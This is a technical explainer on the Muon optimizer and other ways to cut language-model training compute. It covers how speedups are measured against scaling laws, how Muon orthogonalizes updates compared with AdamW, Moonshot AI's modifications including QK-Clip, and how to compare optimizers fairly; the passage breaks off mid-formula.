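# Muon and other ways to cut AI training costs: judging the speedups and their effect on frontier progress

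## What a training speedup is and how it is counted

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that changes a neural network's weights at each step of training. For years the standard optimizer for language models was AdamW, which rescales the update of each weight separately. Muon instead treats each matrix of weights as a whole, and it has begun to replace AdamW since its publication in 2024. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of three large Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, trained them with Muon.

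*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that Muon needs only about 52% of the computation that AdamW needs to reach the same quality. AdamW therefore needs about 1 / 0.52 = 1.92 times as much computation as Muon, and this ratio is the speedup.

Companies care about a speedup like this because it lowers their costs or gets them a better model. Forecasters care because new optimizers supply part of the growth in training efficiency. Many forecasters assume this growth is smooth and exponential, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out. How much a speedup of 1.92 adds to that growth depends on exactly what the number measures.

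### A training run in order

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training begins with random weights and a large amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The program averages the loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

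Next, the program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update, which the program applies to the weights. In the simplest optimizer, the update is the gradient times a small number, the learning rate, with the sign reversed. AdamW and Muon process the gradient further before using it. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of text.

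For example, Liu and colleagues used Muon to train a model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The batch size, which is the number of tokens processed before each update, was about 17 million at first and about 34 million later, so the training took roughly 176,000 updates.

All of this, including the 52% figure, concerns pretraining, the long first stage of training. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, though more computation in pretraining also continues to help.

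Researchers count computation in FLOPs, floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in a run, and a rule of thumb gives it closely enough for most purposes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOPs per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient takes about twice that, or 4 more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those. Excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers, the mixture-of-experts model Moonlight has 15.29 billion parameters and uses 2.24 billion of them for each token. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 2.24 billion × 5.7 trillion, or 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

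That is a small run by current standards. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (2023). The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 6,500 times Moonlight's.

### How loss falls with compute

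Loss falls as compute grows, and it does so regularly enough that researchers can fit a curve to it, a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

L is the loss that a run with compute C reaches. E is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute can get below because text is never wholly predictable. It depends on the text rather than on the model. The constant A sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and the exponent a sets how quickly the curve approaches it.

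Gundlach and colleagues at MIT fitted this curve to tiny Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They set E at 1.9 and found A = 86.2 and a = 0.093. The formula gives a loss of about 4.2 at 10^17 FLOP and 3.7 at 10^18. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a fifth of the gap between the loss and its floor, E. Halving that gap takes about 1,700 times the compute.

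Because this curve is so flat, a 1% difference in the distance to the floor corresponds to a difference of about 11% in compute. A small flaw in an experiment, such as a badly chosen learning rate for one of the two methods, can therefore look like a sizeable saving in compute.

By the 6ND rule, the same C can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal, and L(C) normally describes runs that use it. Liu and colleagues also used compute-optimal runs for their comparison.

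### The speedup as a function of compute

Given two such curves, one for an old method and one for a new method, the speedup is a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old method with compute C. Gundlach and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) is 1.92 at C = 10^21 FLOP, the new method needs about 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP to reach the same loss.

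The speedup is written as f(C) because it can differ between small and large runs. On a chart of the distance to the floor, L − E, against compute, with both axes logarithmic, each scaling law is a straight line that slopes downwards with steepness a. The new method's line lies to the left of the old one's because the new method reaches each loss with less compute. The speedup is the horizontal gap between the lines. Equal gaps on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so parallel lines mean the same speedup for runs of every size. The gap widens towards larger runs if the new line is steeper and narrows if it is flatter.

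Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives the same result in symbols, provided that both methods share the same floor:

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_new) · C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and C drops out.

Gundlach and colleagues found pairs of both sorts. When they compared AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler optimizer, the lines were nearly parallel. In a separate test at a single model size, AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient. The lines diverged when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network that language researchers commonly used before it. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes far more compute to reach. By the formula above, this speedup nearly doubles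 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Because the gain is scale-dependent, any single number for it is true at only one size of run.

A speedup can also shrink and then grow as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated the gain from replacing one published rule for splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens with a later, better one. If the old method's loss stops falling at some level, no amount of compute lets it match the new method below that level, so the speedup there is undefined.

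The result for AdamW and SGD is mild evidence that a change of optimizer brings a constant gain. Muon was not part of that experiment, though, and the models were very small. Liu and colleagues published curves of their own, from five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The compute axis in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* is in PFLOP/s-days, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. In that unit the fitted curves are

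AdamW: L = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)

Neither curve has a floor E. This matters little within a narrow range of compute, but it makes the curves a poor guide to much larger runs. The lines are almost parallel, with AdamW's slightly steeper, so the speedup shrinks slowly as compute grows. With these coefficients, the formula gives a speedup of about 2.3 at the smallest of the five runs and 2.0 at the largest, counting compute by the 6ND rule. Liu and colleagues report 52%, or a speedup of 1.92, which is slightly lower than both, but the difference is too small to draw conclusions from.

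### Effective compute

A better training method benefits a developer in the same way as more compute. The usual measure of this benefit is effective compute, which Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates explains as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The gain must be measured from a fixed starting point, such as the methods of a particular year. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP on a run with Muon, and the speedup over AdamW at this size is 1.92. The effective compute relative to AdamW is then 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP.

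The conversion is this simple only if the speedup is constant. If the speedup depends on the size of the run, so does the multiplier, and any figure for effective compute has to be given with the run size it applies to.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, raises a different problem, which the newsletter mentions in a footnote. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a level that the larger model has already reached, but it does not let the developer with the largest budget go beyond that level. Multiplying that budget by the gain from distillation would therefore overstate the developer's effective compute.

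### Fixed capability, fixed budget and the largest run

"Training is getting cheaper" can refer to different quantities, and reports often slide from one to another.

A training speedup directly measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability. A speedup of 1.92, for example, cuts the required compute to 52% of the original amount. This reduction matters most for catch-up, where a developer with a modest budget wants to reach a level that others have already reached.

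Capability for a fixed budget is how much better a model the same compute can produce. The newsletter's example is two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of training compute. The later one does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Muon's improvement looks much smaller on this measure than on the first. At one PFLOP/s-day, the fitted curves of Liu and colleagues give a loss of 2.61 with AdamW and 2.51 with Muon, a reduction of 4%. The same curves imply that Muon needs about half the compute to reach the same loss as AdamW, but this does not mean that the model is twice as good.

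The cost of the largest run is what the leading developers pay to train their biggest model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. Training can become more efficient while this cost rises, because a developer can put the savings from better methods into a larger run. The cost grows more slowly than the compute because chips are improving. According to the same page, their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

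### The two trends

Whether a speedup of 1.92 is large depends on how fast everything else is changing. Growth in training compute is better documented than the rest. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, those with the largest training runs of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4 to 6). It doubles every 5.2 months and has increased about ten-thousandfold in all. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

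The estimate has held up reasonably well. In its analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from GPT-3 forward to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The projection was 1 × 10^25 FLOP with growth of 4 times a year and 3 × 10^25 FLOP with growth of 5 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. For AI models in general, Epoch AI gives a similar growth rate of 4.4 times a year since 2010.

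The other trend is in training efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, which improves with better algorithms or data. The newsletter claims that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. The evidence for this trend is much weaker, and the newsletter's author warns against trusting any particular number. Researchers can't calculate efficiency from a list of chips and training times, so they have to infer it from models that differ in many ways at once.

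The growth rates of training compute and efficiency multiply. If efficiency grew 3 times a year, an assumed figure, effective compute at the frontier would grow 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Muon raises efficiency only once, when a developer switches from AdamW. At 5 times a year, training compute takes a little under five months to grow by a factor of 1.92. If the reported speedup holds in full for the largest models, adopting Muon therefore increases effective compute by about as much as those months of growth in training compute.

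## How Muon works and how it differs from AdamW

AdamW and Muon start each step from the same gradient, but AdamW calculates the update separately for each weight, while Muon calculates it for a whole weight matrix at once. Most of a large language model's weights are in these matrices. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix to get its output, another list.

### AdamW

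For each weight w, AdamW keeps two moving averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1 and set how far back the averages reach. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. AdamW corrects this by dividing m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t, where t is the number of steps so far. With the corrected averages, the update is

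w ← w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λ · w )

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term λ · w is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

The key step is the division by √v, which in effect gives each weight its own learning rate. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, m / √v is close to 1 or −1, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero while v is not, so the weight barely moves.

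Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that AdamW does not model correlations across the rows and columns of a weight matrix. To see what effect this can have, suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 weight matrix is 1.65 in the two diagonal entries and 1.35 in the other two. This gradient is the sum of a stronger pattern, which is 1.5 in all four entries, and a weaker one, which is 0.15 on the diagonal and −0.15 off it.

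At the first step of training, AdamW's corrected averages are g and g², so m / √v is 1 for all four weights. AdamW therefore changes all four by the same amount, and the weaker pattern disappears from the update. Averaging over many steps makes this effect less extreme, but the example shows that updating every weight equally does not mean updating every pattern equally.

### Muon step by step

Any matrix M can be split into patterns of this kind with the singular value decomposition:

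M = U · S · Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are directions in its output. The columns within each matrix are at right angles to each other. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the strengths of the patterns, called singular values. In the example, these are 3 and 0.3. The ᵀ marks a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

Muon keeps U and V and makes the singular values nearly equal. If they all became exactly 1, the result would be U · Vᵀ. Mathematicians call this step orthogonalization. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, one step of Muon in its current form runs as follows:

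1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, the momentum: M ← μ · M + G, usually with μ = 0.95.
2. Divide M by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to get X.
3. Apply X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The result is O.
4. Multiply O by a scaling factor s, which depends on the shape of the matrix.
5. Add weight decay and update the weights: W ← W − η · (s · O + λ · W).

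In practice, most implementations use a slightly different momentum, due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, which counts the newest gradient more heavily.

The third step is the Newton–Schulz iteration. A program could compute the singular value decomposition directly and set S to 1, but that takes far too long to do at every training step. Newton–Schulz needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast, and it tolerates the low-precision numbers that developers use in training. It works because XXᵀX equals U · S³ · Vᵀ and (XXᵀ)²X equals U · S⁵ · Vᵀ. U and V come out unchanged, and each singular value x becomes

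f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The division in step 2 ensures that every singular value is at most 1 at the start, since the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example it is √(3² + 0.3²) = 3.015, so 3 becomes 0.995 and 0.3 becomes 0.0995. The five steps then give:

| Starting singular value | After division | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
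|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.705 | 1.109 | 0.715 | 1.097 | 0.702 |
| 0.3 | 0.0995 | 0.338 | 0.989 | 0.710 | 1.103 | 0.709 |

The first pattern started ten times as strong as the second, and after five steps their strengths are within about 1% of each other. The resulting matrix has about 0.71 on the diagonal and almost zero elsewhere. AdamW's first update, by contrast, had four equal entries.

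The singular values keep jumping between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of settling at 1, because the coefficients trade accuracy for speed. Jordan, Jin and colleagues, who introduced the optimizer in *Muon* (2024), chose a large first coefficient because small singular values grow by about that factor at each step. In five steps, Muon's coefficients raise a singular value of 0.001 to 0.47. With the simpler coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, the values do converge to 1, but the same singular value would reach only 0.03 in five steps. Fast growth matters because a large matrix has thousands of singular values, and most of them are small after the division. Extremely weak patterns still fall short, with a value of 0.0001 ending at about 0.05.

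This inaccuracy seems to do no harm. Jordan and colleagues found that singular values could be off by as much as 0.3 without making the loss worse. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI tried ten steps instead of five, which made the orthogonalization more accurate but the models no better.

### Why equal strength might help

A few patterns usually dominate the gradient. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in one matrix halfway through training a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The strongest patterns in the momentum were many times stronger than the weakest. AdamW's update was only moderately more balanced than the momentum, while Muon's was well balanced. With Muon, a pattern that is weak in the gradient therefore gets almost as large a share of the update as a dominant one.

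The effect also reaches the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues tested this with a measure called SVD entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) · Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

The σᵢ are the n singular values of a weight matrix. H is 1 if they are all equal and 0 if only one is nonzero. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.3, H is about 0.08. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with Muon and with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens, and H was higher with Muon in over 90% of the weight matrices. The difference was largest in the routers, the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that choose which parameters to use for each token.

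These measurements confirm that Muon spreads learning over more directions, but they don't explain why this should lower the loss. Jordan and colleagues guessed that the weak directions are important for learning even though they are small in the update. But a weak direction might be mostly noise, in which case Muon amplifies the noise.

One explanation that researchers have partly tested concerns rare facts. Part of what a language model learns is a set of links, for example from a country to its capital. Common facts turn up in almost every batch of text and dominate the gradient, while rare ones leave only weak traces. If Muon strengthens those traces, the model should learn rare facts faster. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) supports this in three ways:

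- When its authors applied Muon to only some parts of a model, most of the benefit came from the feed-forward layers and from the value and output matrices of attention. These are the parts that the authors regard as the model's store of facts.
- On data with a few common classes and many rare ones, Muon learned the rare classes better than Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives.
- The authors also proved an advantage of this kind mathematically, though only for a model with a single layer.

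A test on images gives weaker support for the rare-facts explanation. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained small image models on two versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Muon lowered the test loss by 11.5% compared with AdamW on the balanced version, and by 26.0% on a version whose largest class had 450 pictures and whose smallest had 4. This larger gain fits the explanation, but the unbalanced version also had only about a fifth as many pictures, which could have changed the result. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 2.1 percentage points, against 7.4 points for all classes together, so most of the improvement was in more common classes. Akhtar and colleagues caution that one such dataset cannot establish a general result.

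The other well-known explanation is mathematical. Suppose an optimizer may change a weight matrix only by a limited amount and wants the loss to fall as much as possible. The best change depends on how one measures its size:

- If size is the Frobenius norm, the best change follows the gradient, as in plain gradient descent.
- If size is the largest change to any single weight, the best change moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. This is AdamW without its moving averages.
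- If size is the spectral norm, the best change is −U · Vᵀ, which is Muon's update without momentum.

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Limiting an update's spectral norm limits how much the update can change a layer's output. Liu and colleagues consider this a more reasonable limit than AdamW's, because a layer uses its weights to transform whole lists of numbers.

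The derivation is correct, but it covers a single small step and does not show that thousands of such steps reach a low loss sooner. The idea that it explains Muon's success is still a conjecture. The experiments with less accurate orthogonalization suggest that making the patterns roughly equal is enough, and do not particularly favor the exact spectral solution.

Making all singular values equal may not be the best target. *MuCon* (2026) describes a gentler variant that caps singular values at a threshold and leaves smaller ones unchanged. Comparing this variant with Muon could help separate the effect of weakening dominant directions from that of strengthening weak ones, since Muon does both.

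### Shampoo and SOAP

Muon belongs to a family of optimizers that use the structure of the weight matrix. An older member, Shampoo, keeps two moving averages in addition to any momentum:

L ← β · L + (1 − β) · GGᵀ

R ← β · R + (1 − β) · GᵀG

L records how strongly the rows of the gradient vary together, and R does the same for the columns. Shampoo then multiplies the gradient by a negative power of each:

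update = L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4)

These factors shrink the directions in which gradients have been large and enlarge those in which they have been small. If Shampoo does no averaging, L is GGᵀ and R is GᵀG. When G is written as U · S · Vᵀ, each factor contributes S^(−1/2), so the update becomes U · S^(−1/2) · S · S^(−1/2) · Vᵀ. The powers of S cancel, leaving U · Vᵀ. Shampoo without averaging therefore produces the same update as Muon without momentum.

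With averaging, Shampoo accumulates statistics about past gradients and uses them to reshape the current one, while Muon accumulates the gradients themselves and then makes their patterns equally strong. Muon keeps no record of how strong each pattern usually is.

SOAP combines Shampoo with AdamW. It uses L and R to find rotated coordinates in which the rows and columns of the gradient are roughly uncorrelated. It then applies Adam's rule in those coordinates and rotates the result back. If the rotation changes nothing, SOAP is the same as AdamW.

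| Optimizer | What it stores for an m × n matrix | How it forms the update |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Two m × n averages | Divides each entry by its own typical size |
| Shampoo | L (m × m) and R (n × n) | Multiplies the gradient by powers of L and R |
| SOAP | L, R, their rotations and Adam's averages | Applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates |
| Muon | One m × n momentum matrix | Makes all singular values nearly equal |

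L and R can be very large. For a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, which has 67 million weights, they have 285 million entries in total. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP also has sudden jumps in the loss when batches are very large, because its rotation lags behind the current gradients. They removed the jumps by recomputing the rotation at every step and estimating L and R differently. Muon has no such statistics to store or update, but it needs the whole matrix at once and some extra matrix products, which add work to each step.

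### Which weights stay with AdamW

A model trained with Muon still uses AdamW for some of its weights. Some of these, such as biases and the scaling factors in normalization layers, are vectors rather than matrices, so they have no singular values to equalize. AdamW also trains the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which converts numbers into token probabilities. Both are matrices, but Jordan and colleagues found that models do better when AdamW trains them. They offered a theoretical reason for the embeddings but only experimental evidence for the output layer.

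AdamW updates a large share of the parameters in small models. Akhtar and colleagues trained two language models, and Muon updated only 27% of the parameters in the smaller one and 42% in the larger, which had 34 million parameters. In Moonlight, by contrast, the embeddings, which AdamW updates, account for only about 0.7 billion of some 16 billion parameters. Experiments on very small language models therefore test a mix of the two optimizers in which Muon updates a much smaller share of the parameters than it does in a large model.

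Muon's performance also depends on what it treats as a single matrix. Attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates tokens to each other, uses query, key and value matrices, which many programs store as one large matrix for speed. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon works better when it orthogonalizes the updates to the three separately.

### From a blog post to a trillion parameters

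The researcher Keller Jordan and six co-authors described Muon in a post on Jordan's website in December 2024. The name is short for "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Two months earlier, Muon had set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time.

Orthogonalizing gradients predates Muon. David Carlson and colleagues did this in 2015 with singular value decompositions. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues applied momentum after orthogonalization, but a well-tuned version of ordinary gradient descent still beat their method in their best setup. Muon applies momentum first and replaces the slow decomposition with Newton–Schulz, which Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended for Shampoo.

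Jordan and colleagues did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters trained on more than a trillion tokens, whether many chips could share the work efficiently, or whether it would help in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI addressed the question of size in February 2025. It found that the original version lost much of its advantage as models and datasets grew, and made two changes to Muon.

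The first was weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. Without it, the weights and layer outputs kept growing to sizes that the 16-bit numbers used in training represent less precisely. To test weight decay, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal number. Muon without weight decay improved faster at first, but Muon with weight decay eventually reached a lower loss than either that version or AdamW.

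*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why growing weights are a problem. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant often has little effect on the loss, which depends mainly on the matrix's direction. An update of fixed size changes a large matrix's direction less than a small one's, so learning slows as the weights grow. Weight decay keeps the weights at a roughly steady size, which sets how fast their direction changes.

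Moonshot AI's second change concerned the size of the updates. After exact orthogonalization, a matrix with A rows and B columns has as many singular values of 1 as the smaller of A and B. Its squared entries therefore add up to that number. Dividing by the number of entries, A · B, and taking the root gives the root mean square, or RMS, the typical size of an entry:

RMS = 1 / √max(A, B)

The root mean square (RMS) of the original Muon's update is 1/64, or about 0.016, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and half that for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix. The original Muon therefore changed the weights in some matrices much less than in others, solely because their shapes differed. AdamW's updates typically have an RMS of 0.2 to 0.4 whatever the shape. Liu and colleagues multiplied Muon's update by 0.2 · √max(A, B), where A and B are the matrix's dimensions, which brings the RMS to about 0.2 for every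 matrix.

Moonshot AI tested the factor on an 800-million-parameter model with some deliberately elongated matrices. After 4 billion tokens, the validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, was 2.812 with one common factor for all matrices and 2.789 with a separate factor for each shape. The factor also makes the updates about as large as AdamW's, so developers can reuse the learning rate and weight decay they have already tuned for AdamW. Moonshot AI did this in the comparison behind the 52% figure, so the 1.92-fold speedup applies to this modified version of Muon.

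Other versions remain in use. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers three scaling rules for Muon and uses Jordan's original rule by default. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the original rule gives an update about 13 times smaller than Moonshot AI's at the same learning rate. Two experiments that both report results for Muon may therefore have used quite different settings, and a learning rate that suits one version can be much too high or too low for another.

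Attention logits grew too large with Muon as Moonshot AI prepared a much larger model, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In attention, the model multiplies each token's representation by a query matrix and a key matrix to get the token's query and key. The product of one token's query and another's key is an attention logit, which determines how much the first token draws on the second. If logits become extremely large, almost all the attention goes to a single token, and training can become unstable. According to the reading notes *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), the largest logits quickly passed 1,000 in a medium-sized training run with Muon.

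The *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) introduced a remedy called QK-Clip and gave the name MuonClip to its combination with Muon. After each update, the training program checks the largest logit in each of the attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies both the query and the key weights of that head by √(τ / largest logit). Kimi K2 used a threshold of 100, so if a head's largest logit were 400, the program would halve both sets of weights, reducing the logit to 100.

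A more familiar method, soft-capping, passes the logits through a function that limits their size. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that this was not enough because the products of queries and keys keep growing before the cap applies. QK-Clip shrinks the weights that cause the growth, but only in heads that exceed the threshold.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. According to the Chinese reading notes, QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the heads during the first 70,000 steps and then was no longer needed. This is good evidence that Muon with QK-Clip can train a very large model stably, but weaker evidence that a model of this size needs QK-Clip, since the logits grew out of control in a smaller run.

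High logits are not always harmful, either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available model whose largest logit is about 4,800. The maximum stayed within 1% of that value during fine-tuning with both AdamW and Muon, and clipping was unnecessary. Continued growth over a long pretraining run seems more dangerous than any particular value.

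Muon's benefit in fine-tuning is less clear. Liu and colleagues pretrained one model with Muon and one with AdamW, then fine-tuned each with both optimizers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained with Muon in both stages scored 68.0, and the one trained with AdamW in both stages scored 64.6. The model pretrained with AdamW and fine-tuned with Muon scored 62.1. The public model Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8 when they fine-tuned it with Muon and 89.8 with Adam. Results on other tests were mixed. A developer who already has a model trained with AdamW therefore can't count on gaining anything by fine-tuning it with Muon.

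### NorMuon and Hyperball

Researchers have since proposed many variants of Muon. Li and colleagues noticed that Muon's updates, although balanced across patterns, still change some neurons, the rows of a weight matrix, much more than others. After orthogonalization, their variant, NorMuon, divides each row of the update by the square root of a moving average of that row's squared size, which requires storing only one extra number per row.

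Hyperball replaces weight decay by keeping the size of each weight matrix fixed. It scales each update to a set length, applies it, and then rescales the matrix to the Frobenius norm it had at the start of training. The learning rate therefore directly controls how far each update rotates the weights. Wen and colleagues designed Hyperball to work with Muon, AdamW or another optimizer, after experiments in which Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models and datasets grew.

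## Testing a claimed speedup against a well-tuned baseline

A measured speedup can be large because the new method is good or because the baseline was poorly tuned. Researchers often tune their own method carefully but copy the settings of the baseline, usually AdamW, from an earlier paper. If those settings make the baseline even slightly worse, the new method can appear to save a lot of compute.

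These settings, or hyperparameters, are numbers the developer chooses before training starts. For AdamW they include the peak learning rate, the weight decay, the constants β₁ and β₂, the batch size and the length of the warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. After the warmup the learning rate usually falls, often almost to zero by the last step. This rise and fall is the learning-rate schedule.

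### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Decide in advance what to hold equal. Both optimizers can get the same amount of data, the same training time or the same number of tuning runs, and the winner may depend on the choice.
2. Tune both optimizers equally. Each needs its own search, with the same number of trials. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and search again.
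3. Compare only finished runs. Halfway through a schedule the learning rate is still high, and so is the loss. A run planned for 50 billion tokens therefore ends with a lower loss than a run planned for 100 billion has at its midpoint. Each length needs a run of its own.
4. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the data. If both optimizers use the same seeds, each pair of runs differs only in the optimizer.
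5. Convert the gap in loss into compute, using a scaling curve for the tuned baseline.

The last step needs some care. The reducible loss r is the distance to the floor, L − E, and on a scaling curve with exponent a it is proportional to C^(−a). If two methods reach r_old and r_new with the same compute, the new one is worth

f = (r_old / r_new)^(1/a)

times as much compute. Suppose its reducible loss is 2% lower. With an exponent of 0.05, f is (1/0.98)^20, or 1.50. With an exponent of 0.1, it is (1/0.98)^10, or 1.22. The same measurement gives a speedup of 50% or 22%, depending on how steep the curve is.

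The exponent and the floor must also come from the same fit. In an assumed example, the floor is 1.9, the exponent is 0.1, and the old method reaches a loss of 2.600. The new method reaches 2.586, so its reducible loss is 2% lower and the speedup is 1.22. Fitting a curve without a floor near this point gives a smaller exponent, about 0.027, because the total loss falls by a smaller percentage than its reducible part. The total loss is 0.54% lower, which with this exponent also gives a speedup of 1.22. Combining the 2% with the exponent of 0.027 wrongly gives 2.1.

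### How Moonshot AI obtained 52%

For *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Moonshot AI trained five dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They ranged from 399 million parameters trained on 8.9 billion tokens to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 38.9 billion tokens. This is 22 to 26 tokens per parameter, roughly the compute-optimal amount. The batch size grew with the model, from about 0.8 million to 2.1 million tokens.

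Moonshot AI chose AdamW's hyperparameters by grid search, training with many combinations of settings and keeping the best. It reused those settings for Muon without further tuning, which was possible because it had scaled Muon's updates. It then calculated the 52% figure from the scaling curves it had fitted to each optimizer's results.

This design should favor AdamW, the only optimizer that got its own search. Moonshot AI clearly tried to avoid a weak baseline, but the result still depends on how well the grid search tuned AdamW. At the largest of the five runs, the fitted curves give a loss of 2.42 for AdamW and 2.33 for Muon. If better settings had lowered AdamW's loss by about 0.04, half of that gap, the speedup at this size would have been 1.4 instead of 2.0.

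Tuning can easily change the loss by 0.04. Another team had already found the best learning rate for AdamW on a small model. A longer warmup then lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. With Moonshot AI's exponent of 0.054, achieving the same relative drop by adding compute would take about 1.2 times as much.

### Why earlier claims were too high

That example comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), the predecessor of the Hyperball paper. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, most of which had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times from their developers. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens, which they took to be 20 per parameter.

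Wen and colleagues tuned one hyperparameter at a time with the others fixed. They tried every value on a grid and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, cycling through all the hyperparameters until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and data to find which hyperparameters had best values that changed with scale. Only the learning rate did for Muon, while the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size all did for AdamW.

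They retuned only these hyperparameters in six further combinations and fitted formulas to all twelve results to predict the best settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size with the compute-optimal amount of data. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found in the search.

To get a speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of tokens D for each model size:

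L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

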